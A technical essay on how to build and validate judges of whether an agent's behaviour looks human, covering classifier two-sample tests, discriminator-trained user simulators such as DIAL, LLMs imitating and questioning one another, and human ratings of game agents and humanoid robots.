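The procedure starts with a precise question, such as whether a classifier can tell a driving program from commuters in one city, given a minute of motorway driving. The question determines what input the classifier should receive. In *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) trained new classifiers to separate real photographs of bedrooms and faces from the output of image generators. Given raw pixels, the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate against every generator, however good its pictures looked, because the generators left checkerboard patterns. When the pictures were instead converted into features from a network trained to recognise natural photographs, generators of different quality got different scores. Raw pixels suit a test of whether a computer made a picture, but the features come closer to testing whether it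 looks natural.

The question also has to specify a human population. For *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants shopped for clothes with an AI assistant. A classifier trained on these conversations learns how paid participants behave, and customers spending their own money may behave differently. To find out how much people vary, Meshi and colleagues compared separate groups of participants and found no statistically detectable difference in behaviour. The equivalent check for a classifier is to randomly label half of the people "agent" and run the whole procedure. Accuracy well above 50% would point to a flaw in the procedure.

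### Matching tasks and contexts

People and agents should face the same tasks, or the classifier can tell them apart by the task alone. Zerhoudi (2026), in *SimEval-IR*, closely matched the tasks for web search by using recordings of real sessions and letting simulators replace only the clicks. The simulated users therefore had the same pages of search results as the real ones.

Conversations are harder to match because each message changes what follows. *TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sorted 3,866 real customer-service sessions into 762 groups. The customers in each group had contacted the same merchant with similar needs and had similar personality traits. *TRACER* could then compare simulated users with several similar customers instead of treating one customer's conversation as the only correct one.

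Matching should use only facts fixed before the behaviour began. In this dataset, 51% of real users gave the merchant their contact details. When general-purpose language models played the users, the share ranged from 6% to 80% across models. Matching sessions on this outcome would have removed one of the clearest differences between the people and the models.

### Splitting by person and by version

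The next step is to divide the data into one part for training the classifier, another for choosing its settings, and a test part held back until the end. All of one person's recordings belong in the same part. The participants in the shopping study averaged between four and five conversations each, so a random split of conversations would put many people in more than one part. The classifier could then recognise someone's favourite phrases and label the conversation "human" without learning anything about people in general. Simulated conversations that start from the same user profile should stay together for the same reason.

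If the test concerns one version of an agent, all the artificial samples should come from that version, because samples from a less realistic earlier version would make the agent look easier to detect than it is. If the classifier will have to assess future versions, its builder should keep some versions out of training and report the accuracy on them separately.

### A fresh classifier for each agent

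Meshi and colleagues showed that a classifier can fail badly on an agent it was not trained to detect. They built two simulated shoppers, one by giving a language model written instructions and the other by fine-tuning a model on human conversations. A classifier trained to detect the instructed shopper did so perfectly on new conversations, but it detected only 4.1% of the fine-tuned shopper's conversations, to which it gave an average probability of 0.96 of being human. A classifier trained on the fine-tuned shopper detected that shopper perfectly and also detected 96% of the instructed shopper's conversations.

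A single fixed classifier puts every agent's scores on one scale, but it favours agents whose faults were missing from its training data. The alternative is to train a new classifier for each agent, with the same architecture, amount of data and training time. The accuracies are then comparable across agents, although the outputs for individual samples are not. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) applies this approach to 24 user simulators. For each one, the researchers trained a logistic regression on numerical summaries of 5,000 real and 5,000 simulated users. They averaged its accuracy over five random splits, each with 20% of the data held out for testing.

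The result depends on the classifier's capacity, so the report should state it. In the shopping study, a language model that received instructions but no training examples was 57% accurate. A simple classifier using only single words and pairs of words reached 92%, and a fine-tuned language model reached 99%. The simple classifier's score shows that most of the simulated conversations differed from human ones in their choice of words.

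High accuracy may still come from an incidental cue in how the data were recorded. Zerhoudi therefore trains several additional classifiers. One receives only a list of the fields in each record, and another learns from randomly shuffled labels. If either has an AUC of 0.55 or more, Zerhoudi discards the main classifier's result. The AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random sample from one class above a random sample from the other, so guessing gives 0.5. Other versions use only the order of actions or leave out session length, which helps to locate a genuine difference.

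If the classifier detects every agent almost perfectly, its accuracy is no longer useful for ranking them. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest restricting the classifier or measuring the area under its training curve. If a classifier learns to detect one agent after 50 examples and another only after 5,000, the second is presumably more realistic.

### The classifier two-sample test

Testing a classifier on held-out behaviour also answers a standard statistical question, whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution. Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe the classifier two-sample test in five steps:

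1. Label the samples by source and pool them.
2. Shuffle the pool and split it into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test part.
5. Calculate how often accuracy that high would occur if the two sources were identical.

For recordings of people, the random split in step 2 has to become a split by person.

If the sources are identical, each verdict on a balanced test set has a 50% chance of being correct. With n independent test cases, the accuracy has a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/(4n). With 400 cases, the standard deviation is 2.5 percentage points and 95% of results fall between 45.1% and 54.9%, so an accuracy below about 55% is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

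A classifier with a small real advantage will often fall below this threshold. If its true accuracy is 1/2 + ε, the probability that the test detects the difference is approximately

power = Φ((ε√n − z/2) / √(1/4 − ε²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z = 1.96 gives the threshold of 54.9%. With 400 cases and a true accuracy of 55%, the power is 52%, so the test would miss the difference almost half the time. The table gives the figures for other sample sizes.

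| Independent test cases | Accuracy needed to rule out chance | True accuracy that the test detects 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59.8% | 63.8% |
| 400 | 54.9% | 57.0% |
| 1,600 | 52.5% | 53.5% |
| 10,000 | 51.0% | 51.4% |

These numbers hold only if the cases are independent, and excerpts from the same run are not. Suppose the 400 cases are 20 excerpts from each of 20 runs, and the classifier's successes within a run have a correlation of 0.1. A standard formula from survey statistics divides the sample size by 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, which leaves the equivalent of 138 independent cases. The classifier would then need an accuracy of about 58% to rule out chance.

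Even a very large test set cannot reveal differences that the classifier cannot represent, such as differences in the order of turns when it receives only one turn at a time. But a more flexible classifier usually needs more training data, which leaves fewer cases for the test. Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe this as a trade-off between finding a larger difference and measuring it more precisely.

Accuracy also ignores how confident the classifier was. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) finds that a test based on accuracy can lose some power, which matters most when there are few samples and the differences are small. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) instead uses the classifier's probabilities to approximate the test that compares how likely the data are under each hypothesis. The held-out loss is therefore worth reporting alongside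 the accuracy.

### Results near 50% in practice

The same arithmetic applies to human judges. In *PersonaForge* (2026), annotators were right about 51.6% of 64 transcripts, and the paper concludes that they could not reliably distinguish simulated users from real ones. But with 64 cases, they would have needed about 62% to rule out chance. Only 16 of the transcripts were real, so an annotator who always answered "AI" would have scored 75%. The annotators recognised 75% of the real sessions. If that means 12 of the 16, they were right about 21 of the 48 simulated ones (44%), and the average of the two rates is 59%.

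*SWE-Together* (2026) reports its uncertainty more fully. Four annotators compared real users of coding assistants with simulated ones in 156 pairs. Across 312 judgments, they mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 40.5% to 51.6%. The interval includes chance, and the paper describes real and simulated users as generally indistinguishable, but the interval is also compatible with annotators being right 59% of the time. It is also calculated as if the 312 judgments were independent, although each pair was judged twice.

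For other simulators, the judge's accuracy is far from chance. *MIMESIS* (2026) measures how far a judge's accuracy lies from 50%, so 0 means guessing and 50 means perfect separation. Claude Opus 5, playing the user, scored 3.92 out of 5 for resembling people's writing style, but the judge's accuracy was 42 points from chance.

### DIAL

DIAL, which Zhu and colleagues first posted in December 2025, uses discriminators both to train a simulated user and to measure its realism. The simulated user talks to Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. Zhu and colleagues first fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter language model on 160,000 sessions from real users who had consented to research. For each new session, the model receives a real user's profile, a history of that person's earlier sessions and a summary of the session it must imitate, so the real and simulated conversations cover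 similar topics.

Each round of adversarial training starts with a new discriminator, which learns to separate real sessions from those of the latest simulator. The program finds the two messages in each simulated session that most lowered the discriminator's logit, making the session look more artificial. The simulator then writes eight alternatives to each message. If the best alternative raises the logit and the worst lowers it, the program keeps the two as a pair. Direct preference optimization then trains the simulator to prefer the better message in each pair. Each round uses a fixed set of pairs, which limits how much the simulator can exploit a single discriminator.

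To measure realism, Zhu and colleagues trained a discriminator for each version of the simulator on 1,600 sessions and tested it on 400 others. The table shows the Matthews correlation coefficient between the discriminator's predictions and the true labels, multiplied by 100, after different numbers of turns. Guessing gives 0 and perfect classification gives 100. The last column shows how often human judges correctly identified the real session in a set of 100 pairs.

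| Simulator | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Human judges correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 24.3 | 64.7 | 80.1 | 67% |
| After round 1 | 5.5 | 40.6 | 58.3 | 64% |
| After round 2 | 8.2 | 34.7 | 51.3 | 56% |
| After round 3 | 5.5 | 28.0 | 33.9 | 55% |

If the classes are balanced and both kinds of error are equally common, the coefficient is twice the percentage accuracy minus 100, so the fall from 80.1 to 33.9 at turn 10 corresponds to a fall in accuracy from about 90% to 67%. This is a large improvement in realism, but 67% is still far above the threshold of 55% for 400 cases, so the discriminator could still distinguish simulated users from real ones.

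Longer conversations were much easier to classify. For the simulator from round 2, accuracy was 54% after one turn (indistinguishable from chance), 67% after five, 76% after ten and about 90% after 25. Testing only opening messages would have made this simulator look realistic. A report on a realism judge should therefore give the accuracy at several lengths, along with the number of sessions at each length, because the figures for longer conversations exclude short sessions.

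### What the human judges add

The human results point the same way but are much less precise. With 100 pairs, the judges' 55% on the final simulator is consistent with guessing. The fall from 67% to 55% is also uncertain, since chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 8% of the time.

The four judges were members of the research team who already knew how the simulators tended to behave. Each judged 25 pairs per simulator, without knowing which simulator had produced a session. They had two minutes for each pair and learned the right answer after each one. Their familiarity and the feedback probably made them harder to fool than ordinary readers, so their scores are not an estimate of how well the public would do.

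The judges also varied a good deal, with the simulator from round 1 fooling one judge in 24% of pairs and another in 56%. Zhu and colleagues describe the judges' rankings of the four simulators as consistent, with a Kendall's W of 0.39, where 1 means complete agreement. With only four judges and four simulators, though, agreement at least that strong would arise by chance about one time in five. When the researchers resampled the judgments, the full ranking stayed the same in only 19.5% of samples, although the simulators from rounds 2 and 3 each remained in the top two more than 80% of the time.

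### One design for reward and measurement

After the last update, Zhu and colleagues trained a separate discriminator to measure the final simulator, so that discriminator never supplied a reward. This avoids the worst problem with reusing a training discriminator. But the new discriminator had the same design as the ones that had supplied the rewards. All of them were versions of the same 8-billion-parameter language model, were trained with the same settings, and processed the conversation in one direction.

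Three rounds of training had removed differences that this type of classifier finds easily. Training would not have rewarded the removal of differences that the classifier tends to overlook, and those would not show up in the final measurement either. The results do not show whether a larger model, a classifier that reads the conversation in both directions, or a simple word count would record the same fall. An evaluator could find out by training several unrelated classifiers on each version's output.

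Adversarial training made the simulator's word choice more varied, but simple statistics show that some differences from real users remained. In real users' sessions, distinct words made up 49.9% of all words on average. The simulator's figure was 38.2% before adversarial training and 46.1% after round 3.

### Does realism make a simulator useful?

Zhu and colleagues also checked whether the simulated users exposed the chatbot's faults as often as real users did. They compared rates of problems such as cold replies and circular conversations across 14 versions of the chatbot. The correlation between simulated and real rates rose from 0.53 before adversarial training to 0.82 after round 2, then dipped to 0.78 after round 3. The mix of problems also became closer to the mix with real users, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence fell from 0.67 to 0.15.

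With only 14 chatbots, these correlations are imprecise. The 95% intervals are roughly 0 to 0.83 for the first and 0.51 to 0.94 for the highest, so they overlap widely. Another language model, GPT-5, identified the problems in both real and simulated sessions. In a sample of real sessions, a human annotator agreed with only 45% of the problems GPT-5 flagged, though GPT-5 missed only 14% of the problems the annotator found.

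A further test used the simulator from before adversarial training to predict the effect of an update meant to reduce problems in three chatbots. The simulator predicted that problems would increase in all three. Among real users, problems increased significantly in one chatbot and slightly in another, but fell from 1.54% to 1.42% in the third, so the paper's statement that all three moved in the same direction is wrong.

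Zerhoudi's results for web search suggest that a realistic simulator is not necessarily a useful one. Across 48 results, the correlation between how hard a simulator was to detect and how well it ranked search engines was only 0.09. On one collection of searches, two simulators were almost equally easy to detect, with AUCs of 0.91 and 0.92. One produced a ranking close to the correct one, with a Kendall's τ of 0.82 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation). The other clicked on results according to their position, regardless of relevance, and its ranking had a τ of only 0.07. The 48 results come from repeated runs of four simple simulators on two datasets, so 0.09 should not be treated as a general estimate. But anyone using a simulator to test products should check directly whether it gives the same results as real users.

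### Judges that can ask questions

The classifiers described so far judge recordings, but a tester can sometimes set up situations that reveal more. In the shopping study, Meshi and colleagues sent about a fifth of the tasks to a deliberately bad assistant that misread keywords and dwelt on trivial details. Real participants reported more frustration with it than with the good assistant (0.16 against 0.06) and less satisfaction (0.23 against 0.38). A simulator fine-tuned only on conversations with the good assistant also showed more frustration with the bad one, and its reactions matched people's more closely than those of a simulator given only written instructions.

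Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, first posted in May 2026, let the judge ask its own questions, in a test for any two agents that can exchange messages. In the Generalized Turing Test, agent B is the distinguisher. Its hidden partner is equally likely to be another copy of B or agent A under instructions to imitate B. If B identifies its partner correctly with probability p, its distinguishing advantage is

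d(A, B) = p − 1/2

Guessing gives an advantage of 0 and perfect identification gives 1/2. Agent A passes if the advantage is no greater than a chosen tolerance ε. A DIAL discriminator with an accuracy of 67% has an advantage of 0.17.

If B accepts genuine copies of itself at rate q and imitators at rate f, the advantage is d = ½(q − f). In the experiments, GPT-5.4 answered "different" in almost every trial. It correctly rejected Gemini 3.1 Pro's imitation in 36 of 38 trials, but it also rejected its own copies in 32 of 39, so its overall accuracy was only about 56%.

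### Indistinguishable to whom?

An agent that fools one judge may be obvious to another, so a claim that an agent is indistinguishable is incomplete unless the judge is specified. Mitropolsky and colleagues consider a stricter definition that would cover every judge, which requires two agents' replies to have almost the same probability distribution in every possible context, as measured by total variation distance. No experiment can establish this because there are infinitely many contexts, so a practical test relies on a particular judge to choose which ones to try.

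In another version, the judge is a separate agent from both the imitator and its target. DeepSeek-V3.2 accepted imitators as genuine in 83% to 96% of trials on average, depending on the imitator, while Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted them in 0% to 3%. Acceptance rates alone do not measure accuracy, since a judge could reject every imitator by rejecting everyone. Still, an evaluator who used only DeepSeek would have called most of the imitations successful.

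### Results with nine language models

In the main experiment, nine language models imitated and questioned one another across 2,160 trials. The models were current in April 2026, and newer ones have since replaced several. The table shows how often each model succeeded as an imitator and as a distinguisher, averaged over the other eight. A distinguisher that guessed would be right 50% of the time.

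| Model | Success as imitator | Success as distinguisher | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 81.0% | 76.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.1% | 77.2% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7% | 55.0% | 72.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.5% | 68.0% | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.5% | 56.8% | 65.6% |
| Grok 4.20 | 56.5% | 57.8% | 57.1% |
| Mistral Large | 49.5% | 44.8% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 39.5% | 51.3% | 45.4% |
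| Ministral 8B | 38.0% | 51.0% | 44.5% |

The averages rank the models in much the same order as general tests of ability do. But a model's skill at imitation can differ from its skill at detection. GPT-5.4 was by far the best imitator but did little better than chance as a distinguisher. Results for individual pairs are imprecise because most rest on 25 trials with the imitator and 25 with a genuine copy, which gives the advantage a standard error of up to 0.07.

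More questions helped capable judges. When Gemini 3.1 Pro imitated Claude Opus 4.6, Claude's success as the judge rose from 40% with one question to 90% with three or more. Gemini fooled Ministral 8B almost every time, however many questions it could ask. The length of an interactive test therefore belongs in the report, as does the length of a recording.

The judge's instructions also affected its verdicts. Claude Opus 4.6 normally rejected Gemini's imitation in 22 of 40 trials. When the researchers told it to ignore style and identity and to ask at least one question that tested ability, it rejected the imitation in 1 of 25. Asking it to choose difficult questions raised the number of rejections to 5 of 25. Claude had relied heavily on how its partner wrote and seldom detected the imitation from the substance of the answers.

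If A can pass as B in these tests, and B can pass as C, A may still fail to pass as C, because C may ask questions that B would not. Among the nine models, with a tolerance of zero, A passed as C in just under 60% of such cases. Similarly, when imitation learning uses a program in place of a person, as PDM does with its tracking policy, a learner that passes as the program may not pass as the person.

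None of the nine models was imitating a human. To run the test with human targets, an evaluator needs people available to answer, because recorded behaviour doesn't include answers to new questions. The people and the program should get the same number of questions and the same time to answer, and the judge must not know in advance which of them it is questioning.

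## Checking a realism judge against human observers

Most realism judges learn from labels that record who produced each sample, but their users often want to know how human an agent looks. Identity accuracy is how often a classifier correctly classifies behaviour as produced by a person or a program. Perceived human-likeness is how human the behaviour looks to people, whatever its source. One measure is the share of observers who think a person produced the behaviour.

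Suppose that human players bump into a wall in 20% of their recordings of a video game, and a program never does. A recording with a bump must then show a person, so a perfect judge of identity assigns a probability of 1 that the player is human. But if many observers associate bumping into walls with badly written bots, perhaps only 30% of them think the player is a person. A perfect predictor of their opinions gives the same recording 0.3, and both judges are correct. Conversely, a program may move so smoothly that most observers think it is a person, while a classifier identifies it because it only turns by one of six fixed angles.

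*The Challenge of Believability in Video Games* (2010) makes a similar distinction between realism and believability, and warns that human-like agents might not be very believable. Differences in skill add to the problem. *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (Świechowski and Ślęzak, 2025) describes research on a shooting game in which less skilled players were statistical outliers when matched with experts. An observer who has mostly seen experts could easily mistake such players for bots.

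A company that wants to ban bots from an online game needs a judge that correctly identifies them, whereas a designer who wants convincing characters needs to know what players perceive. Świechowski and Ślęzak trained a classifier to detect bots in a tactical war game. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are right with the share of cases it finds, was 0.92, compared with 0.58 for an earlier classifier. This is a strong result for catching bots, but the score doesn't measure which bots players would find convincing.

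### The Navigation Turing Test

Devlin and colleagues compared the two targets directly. The task was to run to one of 16 locations on a large map in a modern 3D video game, which took people 26 seconds on average. Seven players made 140 recordings. The researchers used 100 from four players to train and tune their classifiers, and the other 40, from the remaining three players, to test them.

They also trained two agents by reinforcement learning. The "symbolic" agent received a few numbers, such as its own position and the direction and distance of the target. The "hybrid" agent received the same numbers plus a coarse 32 × 32 image showing the distance to its surroundings. Both earned rewards for approaching and reaching the target quickly, but none for moving like a person.

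Before showing anyone the recordings, the researchers removed cues unrelated to navigation. They hid a label with the computer's name and started every video when the character landed on the main map. They also cut the last one to three seconds of the human videos, because the players stood still while they stopped their recordings by hand, which could have identified them as human. The two videos in each pair had the same target location.

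Sixty assessors, in two groups of 30, watched pairs of videos and chose the video they thought more likely to show a human. Everyone in a group saw the same ten pairs. Six pairs compared a person with an agent, and four compared the two agents. The assessors picked the person 84% of the time against the hybrid agent and 77% of the time against the symbolic agent. When comparing the two agents, the first group chose the hybrid agent 78% of the time and the second group chose it 62% of the time.

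People judged the hybrid agent more human than the symbolic agent in direct comparisons, yet they distinguished it from real players slightly more often. This discrepancy may be an accident of the sample, since the groups saw different videos and there were only six pairs. Video length may also have contributed. When *Navigates Like Me* (Milani, Juliani and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparisons with real players, the videos of the symbolic agent averaged 8.3 seconds and those of the hybrid agent 15.3 seconds, so observers had less time to spot the symbolic agent's faults.

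Both groups compared the same two agents, but the results were 78% in one group and 62% in the other. Devlin and colleagues had matched the characteristics of the agents' videos across the groups, and they suspect that the other videos people had seen affected their choices. Perceived human-likeness may therefore depend on which other videos are in the test.

### Six classifiers trained on true origin

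The researchers trained six classifiers to separate people from agents, using the true origin of each recording as the label and not the assessors' opinions. Two follow the usual designs of discriminators in imitation learning, which are feedforward networks that receive either the character's position at one moment or a single video frame. The other four are recurrent networks or process a whole recording as one picture.

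To compare a classifier with the assessors, the researchers had it choose one video from each pair. The first four classifiers in the table chose the video with the larger share of moments or short excerpts they labelled human, and the last two chose the video with the higher probability. The figures are averages over five training runs.

| Input | Network | Identity accuracy | Agreement with people on pairs of agents |
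|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Feedforward | 0.850 | 0.475 |
| Position | Recurrent | 0.850 | 0.400 |
| Video frames | Feedforward | 0.633 | 0.225 |
| Video frames | Recurrent | 0.767 | 0.425 |
| Path drawn from above | Convolutional | 0.583 | 0.525 |
| Whole video compressed into one image | Convolutional | 0.717 | 0.475 |

The classifiers with the simplest input, a list of positions, identified people best, although the human assessors watched video. Devlin and colleagues think the video classifiers overfitted, which is plausible because the human training data came from only four players. The best classifiers were about as accurate as a typical individual assessor but less accurate than the assessors' majority choice, which was the real person in all 12 pairs that included one.

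The researchers also report how often each classifier agreed with the human majority on those 12 pairs. Because the majority was right about every pair, these figures are necessarily identical to the identity accuracies. They are therefore not separate evidence that the classifiers perceive behaviour as people do.

The researchers also checked whether, on the same pairs, the classifiers scored their choices as more human when more of the assessors agreed. The rank correlations ranged from −0.04 to 0.36. None was statistically significant, which with only 12 pairs requires a correlation of about 0.59.

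No classifier did meaningfully better than chance on pairs of agents. This isn't surprising, because the training gave both agents the same label and so never taught the classifiers to rank them. A classifier's output may depend on a trait that observers don't notice, such as the exact route, and an agent without that trait would score higher even if people found it less human.

The small number of pairs limits these conclusions. An accuracy of 0.850 corresponds to about 10 of 12 pairs, and a classifier that guessed would get at least 10 right 2% of the time. The difference between 0.850 and 0.767 is a single pair, so the order of the architectures is uncertain. There were only eight pairs of agents, and a classifier would need to get at least seven right to rule out guessing. One that agreed with people 70% of the time would do this in only 26% of tests. The study found no sign that the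 classifiers can rank agents, but it could easily have missed a moderate ability.

Devlin and colleagues advise against using the classifiers directly as rewards, since agents can learn to exploit a fixed classifier's errors. They intend the classifiers as a quick substitute for human assessors during development. But a developer comparing two versions of an agent needs to rank them, and the classifiers did poorly at this kind of ranking.

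### What people look for

The replication by Milani and colleagues added a third agent to correct faults the researchers had noticed in the first two. This agent lost reward for swinging the camera quickly, hitting walls and moving too slowly, and it could turn by smaller angles. All three agents were about equally good at reaching the target, so differences in skill cannot explain how people judged them.

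Fifty online participants compared the symbolic agent with real players, another 50 compared the hybrid agent, and 92 compared the new agent. Each judged six pairs. The median participant identified the person in five of the six pairs for both older agents, but in only three for the new agent. The researchers counted an agent as passing the test if the 95% confidence interval for median accuracy included 50%, and only the new agent passed.

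This criterion is lenient because, with six pairs per participant, the median can stay at three even when people are better than chance. It would still be three if everyone had a 57% chance of being right on each pair. All 92 participants also saw the same six pairs, so the result is stronger evidence about those videos than about the agent's behaviour in general.

Participants also explained their choices, and the researchers sorted 395 of these explanations by the features mentioned. The most common were smoothness of movement, responsiveness to the surroundings, and whether the character seemed to have a goal. People generally described human-like movement as smoother, more responsive and more purposeful. But participants who were right more than 80% of the time were more likely to cite smooth movement as a sign of a person, while less accurate participants more often cited it as a sign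 of a machine. The less accurate group seems to have expected machines to move perfectly.

People gave similar reasons whichever agent they were judging. They could identify the older agents by looking for the jerkier character, but this stopped working once the researchers trained an agent to move smoothly. A judge trained to predict these opinions would therefore learn people's current beliefs about machines, which may change as people see better agents.

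Participants were asked which video "navigates more like a human would in the real world", but they interpreted the question differently. One objected that a real person would be badly hurt by jumping from such a height. Another thought a character that bumped into a wall and readjusted was controlled by a distracted human player, although other participants took collisions as a sign of a machine. Of the 53 explanations that the researchers examined for this difference, 11 were clearly about how people play games, two were about real-world movement, and 40 were unclear.

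Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. On a scale from 1 (extremely certain) to 5 (extremely uncertain), the median rating was 2.17 both for the symbolic agent, which people usually identified, and for the new agent, which they did not. Familiarity with video games made no detectable difference. The researchers suspect familiarity would matter more in a full game, since everyone knows what walking and running look like.

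### When an agent seems almost as human as people

A high human-likeness score can depend on which agents are in the comparison. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, trained a simulated hand to open a door, hammer a nail, twirl a pen and move a ball. Their method, MAQ, first compresses short sequences of actions from human demonstrations into a small set of codes. In the best version, the agent chooses one of 16 codes at a time, and a decoder turns that code into nine consecutive actions that suit the current state. The agent still learns to complete the task through reinforcement learning, but it can only use movements that resemble the demonstrations.

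Nineteen evaluators watched pairs of videos in two stages. In the first, one video always showed a human demonstration, and the evaluators had to identify it. In the second, either video could show an agent, and they chose the more human-like one. The table also includes an automatic measure of similarity, which aligns an agent's movements with a person's, allowing for differences in timing, and adds up the distances between them. A random agent scores 0 on this measure and a person scores 1. RLPD, SAC and IQL are standard reinforcement-learning algorithms.

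| Source of behaviour | Chosen over the person in stage one | Share of comparisons won in stage two | Automatic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | – | 74% | 1 |
| MAQ with RLPD | 39% | 71% | 0.56 |
| MAQ with SAC | 34% | 61% | 0.56 |
| MAQ with IQL | 32% | 61% | 0.63 |
| Behavioural cloning | 24% | 43% | 0.16 |
| RLPD | 24% | 38% | 0.10 |
| IQL | 13% | 38% | 0.21 |
| SAC | 19% | 14% | −0.49 |

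People preferred real human behaviour in 74% of its comparisons and the best agent in 71%. These averages understate the difference between the two because most of the opponents were weak. In direct comparisons, people preferred the best agent to the human demonstrations only 39% of the time. If every pairing had been equally common, the human demonstrations and the best agent would each have won about 76% of their comparisons with the other six agents, so the 22-point difference in their direct comparisons, averaged over seven opponents, would leave a gap of about three points.

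Even the 39% is imprecise. It rests on 76 judgments, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 28% to 50% if the judgments are independent. Unless the researchers matched the videos, the evaluators could also have used pace or length as a clue, because people took an average of 451 steps to hammer the nail, while the agents' runs stopped after 200.

For the pen, evaluators' rankings of human-likeness clearly did not match which behaviour was actually human. Six evaluators ranked MAQ with IQL as the most human-like and five ranked plain RLPD first, but only two chose the real human demonstrations. Competence also affected the judgments, as evaluators described agents that threw the hammer or could not lift it as unlike a person for that reason, although a person who had never used the simulated hand might well do the same.

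The automatic measure's ranking of the seven agents has a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the human evaluators' ranking. Both put the three MAQ agents at the top and SAC at the bottom, but the measure ranks MAQ with IQL first, whereas the evaluators ranked MAQ with RLPD first. A high correlation can therefore come from agreement on large, obvious differences, even when the judge is wrong about which of the closest competitors is best.

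### Judges trained on human ratings

The direct way to model perceived human-likeness is to train on people's opinions. In *Trace It Like You Believe It*, Pacheco, Melhart and colleagues asked 89 people to play a game in which an enemy chases them through a maze. The players then watched their own game and marked when the enemy seemed to play like a human. Models trained on these marks predicted whether believability rose or fell from one three-second window to the next with 72.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The enemy was always a program, so the models had to learn differences within artificial behaviour, which they could not have learned from labels of true origin.

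That result comes from one game, and the researchers discarded the data of many participants who made too few marks or unusual ones. For the better of their two labelling methods, they kept 24 of 38 participants. They also cite earlier findings that level design, camera perspective and video length all change people's judgments. A model trained under one set of conditions may therefore mispredict opinions under another.

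Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with humanoid robots in *Towards Motion Turing Test*. They collected 1,000 five-second clips, half of people and half of robots, covering 15 kinds of action. They converted every clip into the same plain, computer-generated body so that raters could not identify the robots by their appearance. Thirty people then rated how human each movement looked from 0 to 5. Real robots came closest to people when dancing, averaging 2.26 against 3.47 for people, and were furthest away when jumping, at 1.20 against 4.43. Human skiing averaged only 3.13, so a score below 5 does not mean that a robot made the movement.

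The researchers trained a network called PTR-Net to predict the average rating from the movement. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.68 with people's ratings and were off by 0.58 points on average. Two general-purpose models from 2025, which had no such training, did much worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a correlation of at most 0.23, even when given worked examples or instructions to analyse posture and coordination, and Qwen3-VL-Plus gave every clip the same score. Newer models may do better, but a model's fluent explanation of a movement is not evidence that it rates the movement as people do.

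The ratings were noisy. Even after the researchers removed the five raters who differed most from the consensus, the remaining 25 had an average correlation of only 0.55 with the average rating, according to the supplement to *Towards Motion Turing Test* (2026). PTR-Net therefore predicted the group's opinion better than a typical rater did, at least on the test clips. But removing the raters who disagreed made the group look more unanimous than it was, and all the raters were students and researchers aged 20 to 30.

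A correlation of 0.68 also doesn't show how well PTR-Net can rank robots. Half of the clips showed people, who usually got higher ratings. If raters had scored every person above every robot, a judge that gave all people one score and all robots a lower one would have a rank correlation of 0.87. The actual ratings overlap, so this judge's correlation would be lower, but much of the 0.68 could still come from separating people from robots. The correlation for robots alone would show how well PTR-Net ranks them. Its score for a new robot, XPeng's IRON, is encouraging: 4.25, close to the raters' 4.36.

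The dataset includes people who deliberately moved like robots, and the ratings they received partly overlapped with those of actual robots. PTR-Net's scores followed the same pattern. That overlap is correct for a model that predicts human opinion, but it would be a fault in one meant to tell people from robots. *I-Robot* trains a classifier on true origin to distinguish people from 38 types of humanoid robot by movement alone, because a clothed robot could pass for someone on surveillance footage and support a false alibi. An investigator would need to know who was there, so it is especially important to detect robots that look human to most observers.

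### Validation before ranking agents

A judge of perceived human-likeness has to agree with people when comparing agents, including agents close in quality. The Navigation Turing Test showed that success at separating people from agents does not guarantee this agreement. The comparisons should also include agents absent from the judge's training, and they need as many independent pairs as any other accuracy test.

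Human disagreement limits how often any judge can agree with individual observers. If 62% of people prefer one agent in a pair and 38% the other, even a judge that always picks the majority's choice will agree with a randomly chosen person only 62% of the time. Comparing the judge with a panel's majority vote removes this limit, but the panel's majority can differ from the wider population's. With the same split, a panel of five would favour the less popular agent 28% of the time and a panel of 31 about 9% of the time. It helps to have a second panel vote on some of the same pairs, because its agreement with the first gives a realistic standard for the judge.

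The number of agents matters as well as the number of pairs. *Unleashing Infinite Motion* (2026) calls Gemini 2.5 Pro a reliable substitute for human perception of generated robot videos because it ranked three methods in the same order as people did. A random ranking would match one time in six. People and the model agreed on all three qualities they rated, but the same three methods were rated each time, and two of them were successive improvements on the first. Agreement on such a sequence is weak evidence that the model would agree with people about closely matched methods.

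*GameAnything* (2026) provides better evidence for a different kind of judge, one that scores the quality of computer-generated games. The judge ranked six AI models exactly as two human annotators did, which a random ordering would do one time in 720. Its scores for 40 games were off by an average of 8.8 points out of 100, so the paper recommends it for comparing models overall and acknowledges that it can misjudge single games. Averaging over many samples can cancel such errors, but not a consistent bias towards one agent.

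The observers, question and presentation used in the validation should match the claim that the ranking will support. Asking which video shows a person encourages observers to look for signs of a program, while asking which shows movement more like a person's in real life encourages them to judge realism. The videos should have the same camera angle and length as in later use. Świechowski and Ślęzak cite evidence that observers judge bots more accurately from a third-person than a first-person view.

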